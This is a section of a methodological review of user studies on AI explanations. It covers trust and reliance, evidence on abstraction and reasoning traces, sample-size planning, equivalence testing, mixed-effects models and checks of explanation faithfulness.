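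Other evidence suggests a looser connection between trust and reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.26 between trust ratings and how often people used the AI's explanation to make their final decision, which corresponds to about 7 per cent of the variation. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to trust the system less. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." A version of an explanation that encourages checking could therefore get low trust ratings from the people who use it well.

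People who have little trust in a system may still rely on it heavily when they have no good alternative. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) criticised AI for inventing facts and being bad at mathematics, but used it because it was available at two in the morning, when human experts were not. In Johnson and colleagues' study of security warnings, the explanations became more actionable but rated trust stayed the same. A high trust rating also can't show that an explanation is faithful, since readers usually can't see what the system did.

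### Passengers in a driving simulator

Omeiza and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that deliberately varied the level of abstraction and asked about feelings close to trust. After each of three simulated rides, 39 passengers rated from 1 to 7 how safe and anxious they felt, and whether they felt like taking control. During the rides, they could press a button whenever the car's decision or explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe.

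The abstract version called cyclists "vehicles", pedestrians "road users" and traffic lights "traffic signs", and did not give the colour of the light. This hid any recognition errors, which were visible in the two rides with specific wording, at rates of about 5 and 50 per cent. The table gives the averages and the actual length of each ride.

| | Abstract | Specific, 5% errors | Specific, 50% errors |
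|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |
| Length of ride | 330 seconds | 256 seconds | 274 seconds |

The abstract ride and the 50 per cent ride differed in both wording and visible errors, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the wording. The two specific rides used the same style of wording, and passengers felt significantly less safe and more anxious on the one where half of the explanations were wrong.

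Comparing the abstract ride with the 5 per cent ride comes closest to testing wording alone, and passengers felt almost equally safe and almost equally anxious on the two. However, Omeiza and colleagues write in the opening summary of their 2024 paper that passengers felt safer with specific explanations when the car made few errors. The difference was 0.04 points on a seven-point scale and was not significant.

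Passengers' wish to take over the driving is the only rating that might have depended on how specific the explanations were. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023) reported in *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* that this wish was stronger with specific explanations than with abstract ones (p = 0.037). They suggest that detail helped passengers judge the car's actions and notice where they would have driven differently. But this was one of three outcomes, and the result would not pass a Bonferroni correction.

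The 2023 and 2024 papers almost certainly describe the same experiment, so a review of the evidence should count them as one study. They report the same number of participants and identical averages. The 2023 paper mentions only the abstract ride and the 5 per cent ride, but its average safety ranks of 2.15 and 2.22 must come from a ranking of all three rides. If participants had ranked only two rides, the averages would add up to 3.

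In the 2024 paper, passengers also wanted to take over more on the 50 per cent ride than on the abstract one. Omeiza and colleagues report a p-value of 0.017, which they say is corrected for multiple comparisons. But the published ranks give about 0.017 before the correction and 0.05 after it, so the evidence that either the wording or the errors made passengers want control is weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

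The button presses record behaviour, but they do not measure reliance because the button had no effect on the car. The abstract ride was also longer, which gave passengers more time to press. Per minute, they pressed 0.41 times on the abstract ride, 0.38 times on the 5 per cent ride and 1.07 times on the 50 per cent ride. The errors bothered people, but the abstract wording made little difference.

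Passengers could not take control, and the car drove correctly throughout, so the experiment can't show whether abstract wording creates false trust. One passenger's comment suggests that it might. With general words like "vehicle", the passenger said, "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings", although the wording had not improved the car's recognition. Staying calm was reasonable on these rides because the errors never affected the driving, but it would be dangerous in a car about to misjudge a cyclist.

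A ride with specific wording and no errors would isolate the effect of the wording. To study errors with abstract wording, the car would have to make mistakes that passengers can notice even when it uses broad terms, such as announcing a vehicle where there is a pedestrian. If passengers could brake, and the ride included a few moments when they should, the study could also measure reliance and false trust.

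### Reasoning traces, summaries and arguments on both sides

Language models can show people their reasoning in full, which often takes pages, or summarise it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026) compares these options by measuring behaviour. The researchers recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's engineering entrance exam. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems themselves.

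Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment on top of a base payment of $3. Four of the problems were the same for everyone and the others varied. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

- The first group saw only the answer.
- The second also saw the reasoning trace, the full text that the model DeepSeek R1 had produced before answering.
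- The third saw a summary of this trace, written by another model.
- The fourth saw an explanation, written afterwards, that argued for the answer.
- The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards.

| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
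| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They conclude that reasoning traces and arguments for the answer increased it compared with no explanation. But in their own figures, false trust was highest in the group without explanations. If false trust is instead defined as the share of wrong answers that people accepted, only arguments for the answer increased it, by about four percentage points.

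The measured effect of the reasoning trace depends heavily on how false trust is defined. People accepted almost exactly the same share of wrong answers with the trace as without it, but their false trust fell from 47.3 to 41.9 per cent because they accepted more of the right answers.

The table shows that both the summary and the arguments for and against led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, although the researchers also write that only the arguments for and against did so. These two-sided arguments had the lowest rate of accepted wrong answers, which makes sense because they gave people a reason to doubt each answer. But the results include no significance tests. A rough test that treats all judgments as independent gives a p-value of about 0.3 for the comparison with no explanation, and about 0.12 for the largest gap in accepted wrong answers, which is between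 one-sided and two-sided arguments. Two-sided explanations therefore look promising, but these results don't establish that they help.

The comparison most relevant to abstraction is between the full trace and its summary. People accepted more right answers with the trace than with the summary (75 per cent compared with 66) and slightly more wrong ones (54 compared with 51). Neither difference is significant in the same rough test, so the study doesn't show which level of detail is better. The summary was also much shorter, and the model that wrote it may have introduced mistakes.

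The effect of a summary may depend on what the reader knows. With the summary, accuracy was 79.2 per cent among people who said they knew the answer, 51.8 per cent among those who thought they could solve the problem with more time, and 57.0 per cent among those who said they couldn't solve it. This pattern could easily be due to chance, because the first figure may come from as few as 24 judgments and there is no obvious reason why people with some idea of the solution should do worse than people with none.

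People also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided arguments helpful 83.0 per cent of the time, more than any other explanation, although these arguments led them to accept the most wrong answers. The reasoning trace came last at 56.5 per cent. People accepted the AI's answer more often when they found the trace helpful (86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 35.6 per cent when they found it unhelpful), but they judged the answer correctly less often (55.8 per cent compared with 66.7 per cent).

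### Studies that measured only ratings

Two other studies from 2026 measured trust only by asking people about it. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts that explained the predictions of seven systems, once with and once without a text written by a language model. After each chart, people rated their understanding of how the system worked and their trust in its prediction from 1 to 5. The text raised the rating for understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and for trust from 3.76 to 4.01.

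The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gain in trust went along with the gain in perceived understanding. It multiplies two numbers:

- The text raised perceived understanding by 0.351 points.
- Each extra point of perceived understanding went with 0.682 extra points of trust.

The product is 0.239, which is nearly all of the total gain in trust of 0.255 points. The remaining 0.016 was not significant.

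This does not prove that understanding caused the trust. People rated both their understanding and their trust for the same chart, so anyone impressed by the text could have rated both higher. Truss and colleagues point out that a logical-sounding text may create an illusion of understanding.

The texts may also have increased trust more directly. The researchers asked the language model to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. Beside one image, people read that such images had helped inspectors find 93 per cent of defects instead of 82. This is a reason to trust the system whether or not they understood the image, and this case had among the largest gains in both ratings.

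Truss and colleagues varied whether participants saw a text, not how abstract it was, but their result suggests a risk for experiments on abstraction. A more detailed version could make people feel they understand more, and so trust more, even if they learn nothing from it. An experimenter can check this by running the same analysis with comprehension test scores in place of perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues also recommend adding comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of reliance.

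The study of software agents in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* comes closer to varying abstraction. A contrastive explanation says why an agent did one thing instead of another, and leaves out reasons that don't bear on the difference. This is a form of removal. In one example, an agent uses its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
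- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, whose office has a coffee machine, was out.
- It preferred using its own card to borrowing one.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

If someone asks why it didn't borrow a colleague's card, only two parts remain: it had its own card and preferred to use it.

Winikoff, who ran the study, randomly assigned people to full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. They read about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each, and rated their trust in each system from 1 to 5. The analysis covered 104 people. These are the median ratings:

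| | Contrastive | Full | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.50 | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.50 |

Trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.04 for the drone). Neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. Another passage in the paper swaps the robot and drone medians for full explanations, but full explanations have the lowest median for both systems either way.

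In two of the six situations, people who read full explanations were also significantly less sure that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Winikoff suggests that explanations that are too long or complex may reduce trust. The full explanations may also have given people reasons to question a decision they would otherwise have accepted.

Excluding some participants could have affected these results. Winikoff left out 27 of the 131 people who had passed the attention checks, because their answer to a single question about trust didn't match their answers to a longer set. This excludes people based on the outcome the experiment was meant to measure. If one kind of explanation made people less certain how much they trusted the system, more of its readers would have been excluded. Reporting the results with and without these 27 people would show whether excluding them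 made a difference.

Ratings also depend on the person. People who trusted technology in general gave higher ratings to the robot (a correlation of 0.52) and the drone (0.38). Winikoff asked about general trust in technology before showing the systems, which is good practice because the explanations can't influence the answers. The experimenter can then check whether the groups had similar attitudes at the start.

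Winikoff regarded both systems as trustworthy, so higher trust counted as a success. But people who read only the two reasons about the staff card might also trust an agent that had overlooked something important. A study could test whether the shorter explanations help people notice bad choices by including situations in which the agent makes one and asking participants whether to let it go ahead.

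## Planning the sample and analysing the results

An experiment that measures comprehension, mental effort and trust produces dozens of numbers, and some will look striking by chance. An experimenter can guard against this by deciding in advance how many people to test, which comparison matters most and how to analyse it. An invented study shows what these decisions involve.

### A prediction registered in advance

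The study tests whether clustering helps people learn why some flowers have a scent. One group reads detailed explanations that give each flower's habitat, and the other reads abstract ones that give it as "water or mud". The example flowers cover both habitats, so both groups have the information they need. Everyone then takes a transfer task with 20 new flowers, each worth 5 points out of 100.

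The experimenter predicts that readers of the abstract explanations will score higher on average. They preregister the study by publicly recording the prediction and the plan before collecting data. The plan gives the number of participants, the main outcome, the rules for excluding people and the analysis.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) cites a comparison of standard psychology articles with Registered Reports, which journals accept based on the study plan, before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the standard articles and 44 per cent of the Registered Reports. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports, but the gap is so large that selective reporting probably explains much of it.

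The plan should also specify when data collection stops. In a simulation by Patra and Jha, checking the data 100 times and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produced false positives in 37.6 per cent of studies instead of 5 per cent.

Researchers can correct a registered plan if they disclose the correction. Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (*In the Heart of the Beholder*, 2026) registered a study of how much of a logical proof people need to see, then found that they had based its sensitivity calculation on the wrong statistical test. They corrected the registration and reported the mistake.

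### How many people to test

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if a true difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent, which means accepting that one study in five will miss the effect. For two separate groups, the approximate number of people per group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the significance threshold of 0.05, and 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent power. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a difference of 10 points (two flowers) gives d = 0.5 and n = 63. The exact answer is 64, because researchers also have to estimate the standard deviation.

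| What each person reads | Difference to detect | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| One of two versions | 0.5 standard deviations (10 points) | 64 per group |
| One of two versions | 0.4 (8 points) | 100 per group |
| One of two versions | 0.3 (6 points) | 176 per group |
| One of four versions, comparing all six pairs | 0.5 (10 points) | 99 per group |
| Both versions | 0.5, measured on each person's change | 34 in all |

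Four versions make six pairs to compare, so the Bonferroni correction replaces 1.96 in the formula with 2.64. This gives 97 people per group, or 99 by the exact calculation.

The figure of 34 applies when the average change is half the standard deviation of people's changes. For a 10-point difference, this is true if people's two scores have a correlation of 0.5. The study would need about 53 people if the correlation were 0.2 and about 15 if it were 0.8. Carry-over would still make this design a poor choice here.

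The study should be designed to detect the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Copying an effect size from an earlier paper is risky. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, warn that published effects tend to be exaggerated and recommend assuming 0.3 or 0.4 standard deviations in psychology.

Many studies of explanations are too small to detect effects of that size. With two groups of 19, as in the 2026 logic-program experiment, a study can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, or 19 points in the invented study. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, 21 purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer. With 16 participants split into two equal groups, a study can reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.5 standard deviations.

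Larger samples are feasible online. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) planned for 318 people in six groups and recruited 320. It calculated 53 people per group for an overall test of whether three groups differ at all. Finding out which of them differ usually takes more people.

Recruitment can fall short even when the plan is good. In another study, Borgwardt and colleagues wanted 158 computer science students for a comparison of two ways of explaining why a conclusion doesn't follow. They recruited only 63, which cut the power from 80 per cent to about 40. The test was also too easy. All three groups averaged around 21 out of 24, which left little room for a better explanation to raise the score. A pilot with a few students might have revealed this ceiling effect.

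### Differences and equivalence

Suppose 64 people in each group finish the invented study. Readers of the abstract explanations average 78 per cent and readers of the detailed ones 70, with a standard deviation of 20 points in both groups. The standard error of this 8-point difference, which measures how much the difference would typically vary between samples, is 20 × √(2/64), or about 3.5 points.

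The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1 to 15 points, about two standard errors on either side of the 8-point gap. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 per cent of such intervals would contain the true difference. The result supports the prediction (p = 0.025), but the benefit could be as small as a fifth of a flower or as large as three.

If the gap had been only 1 point (p = 0.78), the non-significant result wouldn't have shown that the explanations work equally well. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a way to test for that. The experimenter first decides which differences are too small to matter, such as those below 5 points (one flower). One test then checks whether the data rule out a disadvantage of at least 5 points, and another checks whether they rule out an advantage of at least 5.

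Both tests must be significant, which happens exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and 5 points. The interval is 90 per cent because each test allows a 5 per cent error at one end. For an observed gap of 1 point, the interval runs from −4.9 to 6.9. The data rule out a disadvantage of 5 points or more (p = 0.046) but not an advantage of that size (p = 0.13), so they don't show that the explanations are equivalent.

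With 64 people per group and this standard deviation, the study could not have shown equivalence within 5 points, because even identical averages would give an interval from −5.9 to 5.9. Showing it with 80 per cent power would take about 275 people per group, assuming the true difference is zero.

The two kinds of test can give four combinations of results:

| People per group | Gap | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
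|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1.0 to 15.0 | 2.1 to 13.9 | There is a difference, which may matter |
| 64 | 1 | −6.0 to 8.0 | −4.9 to 6.9 | Undecided |
| 275 | 1 | −2.4 to 4.4 | −1.8 to 3.8 | Equivalent within 5 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.7 to 4.3 | 1.0 to 4.0 | There is a difference, but it is too small to matter |

The experimenter has to choose the 5-point limit before seeing the data, because anyone who has seen the results can pick a limit that fits them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats limits calculated from the data as exclusion bounds, which give the size of effect the data rule out but don't establish equivalence.

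In the proof study by Borgwardt and colleagues, ninety-five people each studied two proofs about invented worlds. Before one of the proofs, a video taught them background relevant to about half of its steps. The researchers expected this training to make people open fewer steps, work faster and find the task easier. They found no significant difference and concluded that people behaved similarly with and without the training.

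A rough check of that conclusion, using the published statistics, puts the 90 per cent interval for each of the three outcomes within about 0.3 standard deviations of zero, so the training had a small effect at most. Expertise may still matter, because a short video may not make anyone an expert. In follow-up interviews, some people said they had opened the whole proof because they doubted what they had learned from the video.

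### The cases are a sample too

The 20 test flowers are a sample of all the flowers the experimenter could have chosen, just as the participants are a sample of people. Suppose the true benefit of clustering varies between flowers with a standard deviation of 20 points. Averaging over 20 flowers then leaves a standard error of 20/√20, or about 4.5 points, however many people take part.

Combining this with the 3.5 points from the sample of people gives a standard error of 5.7. The 95 per cent interval for the 8-point gap, which was 1 to 15, widens to roughly −3 to 19. The narrower interval is right for a conclusion about these 20 flowers, and the wider one for a conclusion about similar flowers in general.

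Standard power formulas ignore this variation, as *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* (2014) points out, so 64 people per group is a minimum. Brysbaert and Stevens explain that a study with very few cases may have too little power however many people take part. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared automatic scores with people's ratings on only 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, so it could reliably detect only correlations of at least 0.5.

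A study can include more cases without a longer session if each person sees only some of them, an approach that *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* discusses. It cites simulations in which small effects required over 100 cases. Someone who repeats the study should use new flowers, as *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends, in case the result depended on the original ones.

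Researchers disagree about how to choose cases. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that the choice should mainly help isolate the cause of an effect, rather than make the chosen cases resemble those left out. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025), which develops this argument, warns that averaging over cases hides confounds and proposes plotting the result for each one. Such a plot is useful whichever side is right. If all the benefit of clustering came from two flowers that grow in mud, the plot would show it. Preferences between the shortened proofs about ships and storms may also have depended on the scenario.

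### A model with people and cases

The invented study produces 128 × 20 = 2,560 answers, but they carry less information than answers from 2,560 people would. A mixed-effects model estimates the effect of the explanation while allowing for differences between people and between cases.

Because each answer is right or wrong, the model predicts the log-odds of a correct answer. If someone has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and the natural logarithm of 2.33 is 0.85. For person i and flower j, the model is:

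log-odds = b₀ + b₁Aᵢ + uᵢ + wⱼ + vⱼAᵢ

A is 1 for the abstract explanation and 0 for the detailed one. The other terms mean:

- **b₀** is the log-odds for a typical person who read the detailed explanation and is judging a typical flower.
- **b₁** is the average effect of reading the abstract explanation instead.
- **uᵢ** is how much better or worse than average person i is at the task.
- **wⱼ** is how much easier or harder than average flower j is.
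- **vⱼ** is how much more or less than average the abstract explanation helps with flower j.

If b₀ is 0.85 and b₁ is 0.42, the abstract explanation raises a typical person's chance of being right about a typical flower from 70 to 78 per cent. This increase multiplies the odds of being right by about 1.5, which papers report as an odds ratio.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a similar model to analyse 14,789 judgments by 1,277 people of whether a person or an AI had written a text. The model had terms for participants and for the 678 texts.

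When everyone sees both conditions, the model can also estimate how much the effect varies between people. In the study by Truss and colleagues, explanatory text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on average, but the effect had a standard deviation of 0.49 between people. If the effects follow a bell curve, the text lowered the rating for about a quarter of people.

A result from a mixed-effects model can still be unreliable. An appendix to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* uses such a model to compare two-sided arguments (for and against an answer) with the other conditions. When the AI was wrong, the odds that people accepted its answer were 1.73 times as high with one-sided arguments as with two-sided ones (95 per cent interval 1.11 to 2.70, p = 0.017).

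This is stronger evidence than the raw percentages suggested, but there are two reasons for caution. The study compared two-sided arguments with four other conditions, and the p-value of 0.017 is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125. The interval is also suspiciously narrow. Treating all judgments as independent gives an interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.7, and allowing for differences between people and problems should not normally make it narrower.

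### Expertise and crossed designs

An interaction means that the effect of one thing depends on another. The 8-point gap in the invented study could hide a difference between newcomers and gardeners:

| | Detailed | Abstract | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 60 | 73 | 13 |
| Gardeners | 80 | 83 | 3 |

With 32 people in each average, the gain from clustering is significant for newcomers (p = 0.01) but not for gardeners (p = 0.55). To find out whether clustering helps newcomers more, the experimenter has to test the 10-point difference between the gains directly. Its 95 per cent interval runs from −4 to 24 (p = 0.16), so the study doesn't show that newcomers benefit more, even though only their gain is significant. Detecting an interaction of 10 points with 80 per cent power takes about 500 people, four times as many as detecting an average effect of 10 points.

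The model needs a term for expertise and another for the interaction between expertise and the explanation. The first accounts for gardeners scoring higher in general, but only the second shows whether the explanation helps them more or less than it helps other participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that most studies only ask participants to rate their own knowledge. It recommends also reporting more objective indicators, such as years of experience or relevant qualifications.

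Crossing removal with clustering is an efficient way to study both. Suppose four groups of 32 people get these average scores:

| | No clustering | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 68 | 76 |
| Removal | 72 | 80 |

Clustering adds 8 points with or without removal, and removal adds 4 with or without clustering. Everyone's score contributes to both estimates, so each estimate compares 64 people with 64 others. With 128 people, the study therefore has 80 per cent power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation for each operation. Comparing all six pairs of groups with the same power would require 396 people. If the group with both changes had scored 90 instead of 80, the effect of clustering would depend on removal, and the experimenter should report it separately with and without removal.

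Saribatur and colleagues analysed their 2025 experiment in this way and found no significant effect of clustering (p = 0.26), removal (p = 0.39) or their interaction (p = 0.63). Their 2026 study had the same four groups, but they reported only an analysis that treated them as four separate conditions. A crossed analysis of those data could have reliably detected effects of about 0.6 standard deviations, even with such uneven groups.

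### Ratings, exclusions and several outcomes

Different outcomes need different models. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) analyses accuracy with a logistic model like the one for the flowers, times on a logarithmic scale, and confidence ratings with an ordinal model. Ratings have an order, but the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 6 to 7. An ordinal model assumes that each rating reflects a continuous opinion and estimates the points on that continuum at which people move from one rating to the next.

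*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) fits an ordinal model to ratings, with terms for people and cases. *Less or More* (2025) uses an ordinal model for people's rankings of four conditions. Truss and colleagues' software couldn't fit an ordinal model with a term for each person, so they repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of participants, keeping each person's 14 ratings together.

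The invented study excludes people who fail a question about the instructions. If the experimenter expects to lose 10 per cent of participants, recruiting 143 should leave 128. The paper should also give the results with everyone included. When Truss and colleagues left out nine people who admitted that they had answered at random or consulted outside resources, the effect on perceived understanding changed only from 0.35 to 0.37.

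Borgwardt and colleagues excluded people who got at least three of five questions about a proof wrong. If the training helped people pass this check, the exclusions could have hidden part of its benefit.

Testing more outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. With three independent tests at the 0.05 level and no true effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 14 per cent, and with eight it is 34 per cent. In the invented study, the transfer score is the main outcome and is tested at 0.05. Mental effort, trust and satisfaction form a separate group, and their three tests are corrected for multiple comparisons.

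Holm's method is a good choice because it controls false positives as well as the Bonferroni correction does but misses fewer real effects. With three tests, the experimenter compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first that is above its threshold. If the p-values are 0.012, 0.021 and 0.20, Holm's method finds two significant results and Bonferroni only one. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that the two tests in an equivalence test need no correction, because a difference can't be both below −5 and above 5.

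### What to report

In their 2025 review, Zhang and colleagues call for standard reporting guidelines for user studies of explanations. A paper on levels of abstraction should include:

- The full text of every explanation, how the researchers produced it, and its length and number of errors.
- A link to the registered plan, with the date and reason for every change.
- The planned sample size, the difference it was meant to detect and the statistical test behind the calculation.
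- How many people started, finished and were left out at each level, with totals that agree. (The 2025 logic-program experiment reports 71 participants, but its gender counts add up to 87.)
- How the researchers assigned people to levels, and what each person saw and in what order.
- Participants' relevant knowledge and how the researchers measured it.
- How the researchers chose the cases, and the results for each case.
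- The average, standard deviation and number of people for every outcome at every level, including outcomes that showed no difference.
- A confidence interval for each difference, and the smallest difference that would matter.
- Every term in the statistical model, the number of comparisons and the method of correction.
- The anonymised data and the analysis code.

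## What the results can and cannot say about explanation quality

A well-run study may find that people make fewer mistakes with an abstract explanation than with a detailed one. The test scores alone do not show that the abstract explanation is good, that its readers know what it leaves out, or that it will help people in practice.

### Clear but false explanations

People can understand an explanation that is wrong about the system. A passenger who hears that the car "stopped for the cone" will understand this even if the car was reacting to a vehicle that wasn't there. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) cites Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the system, and plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to users. Participants can judge plausibility from the text, but they usually can't judge faithfulness because they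 can't see what the system did.

Participants' trust is no better a guide to explanation quality. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

Simulation tasks can check whether an explanation is faithful, because the right answers are the system's real outputs. But a false explanation should lead readers to wrong predictions only in test cases where the false reason and the real one point to different decisions. Suppose a loan system decides by postcode, and the explanation cites income. If income and postcode point to the same decision for 90 of 100 test applicants, readers who follow the explanation will still predict those 90 decisions correctly. To catch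 the error, the experimenter needs more cases where the two point to different decisions, such as well-paid applicants from postcodes that the system rejects.

It is safer to check faithfulness directly, before anyone reads the explanation. The basic method is to change the input and see what the system does. In a simulator, an engineer can replay the car's stop without the cyclist. If the car drives on, the cyclist mattered. If it still stops, either the explanation is wrong or the car had a second reason to stop.

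The same method can check an abstraction. If the abstraction removes only irrelevant details, changing those details should make no difference, so the car should stop whatever the colour of the cyclist's jacket. If the abstraction replaces "cyclist" with "vehicle", the car should also stop for a van or a motorbike.

For systems with many inputs, researchers automate the check for faithfulness with a deletion test. They remove inputs in the order the explanation ranks them and measure how much the output changes. If the ranking is faithful, removing the first few should change the output a lot. A weakness of this test is that removing an input can create a case unlike any the system normally handles. A stability test makes small changes to the input and checks that the explanation stays roughly the same. Passing it doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, since one that always names the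 weather as the cause would also pass.

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) compared both tests with ratings of faithfulness by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The ratings had a correlation of 0.75 with one measure of stability but only −0.13 with the deletion test, so they were a poor substitute for the deletion test. Part of the correlation with stability may come from differences between the two explanation methods tested, since SHAP was generally both more stable and rated more faithful than LIME.

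### Knowing what an explanation leaves out

People who understand the contents of an explanation may still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They read about a system that predicts whether someone is at high risk of a chronic disease. For 101 of them, the system was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted health measurements, and for the other 99 it was a decision tree. The researchers chose these simple models so that every explanation would be exactly faithful, so any misunderstanding came from how people read the explanations and not from errors in them.

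Each person saw four kinds of explanation in random order, each about a different disease:

- a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall
- a chart of how one person's result would change as two measurements varied
- a sentence giving the smallest change that would alter one person's result
- the model itself, as a formula or a tree

After each explanation, people judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer", and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. One statement was about information in the explanation, and the other was about something the explanation left open, so its correct answer was "cannot infer". For example, the bar chart shows how much body mass index matters, but not whether a higher index raises the predicted risk.

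For statements about the explanations' contents, people were right 85 per cent of the time with the two-measurement chart, 68 per cent with the bar chart, 53 per cent with the smallest change and 50 per cent with the model itself. They did worse on statements that the explanations left open. Their best result was 39 per cent, with the smallest change, compared with 33 per cent for guessing among three answers. People did significantly worse than that with the other three explanations.

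For all four kinds of explanation, people who correctly answered questions about the contents were more confident than those who didn't. On the open questions, people who misread the explanation were more confident than those who saw its limits, but this difference was significant only for the bar chart (p < 0.001) and the model itself (p = 0.03). The paper's general conclusion that people are overconfident when they misread explanations is therefore too broad.

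"Cannot infer" is also an ambiguous answer. Someone who doesn't understand the explanation may choose it with low confidence and get a point for recognising the explanation's limits. This could produce the reversal and could also explain why some of the harder explanations seemed less misleading. If so, people who did badly on questions about the explanation's contents should have done better on the open questions, but Xuan and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two scores (p = 0.10). Adding "I don't understand the explanation" as a fourth answer would help to distinguish confusion from recognition of the explanation's limits.

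The findings resemble the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work more deeply than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil discovered it. They asked people to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. After writing step-by-step explanations of four of them, people rated their own understanding lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

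One proposed cause, closely related to abstraction, is that people may confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts produce that behaviour (*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*). A passenger who learns that the car stops for anything on wheels may likewise feel that they know how it recognises wheels.

An experimenter can adapt Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to compare levels of abstraction. After reading an explanation, people rate their understanding, write down how the system reaches its decisions and rate their understanding again. If the rating falls further after the abstract version than after the detailed one, the abstract version probably created a greater illusion of understanding.

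The misreadings can't be blamed on abstraction alone, because people also misread the model itself, which left out the least information. More information may not correct a misreading. In interviews for *Explanation Navigator*, nine people saw three explanations of a credit decision, first separately and then together. The three combined answered every question, but people often picked a favourite and used the others to confirm what they had wrongly inferred from it.

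The online experiment in the same paper tested two remedies. Participants saw either a chart of how much each factor contributed to an applicant's score or curves showing how the score would change with each factor. Some also used a chatbot that told them when the explanation couldn't answer their question. Others used a chatbot that did this and then gave them a second explanation that could. Everyone later took a ten-question test without the chatbot. The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation", and the table shows how often people recognised these six.

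| | Contribution chart | What-if curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot pointed out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot also gave a second explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study and may have learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. But they did better on the questions the explanation could answer, so they weren't choosing it every time.

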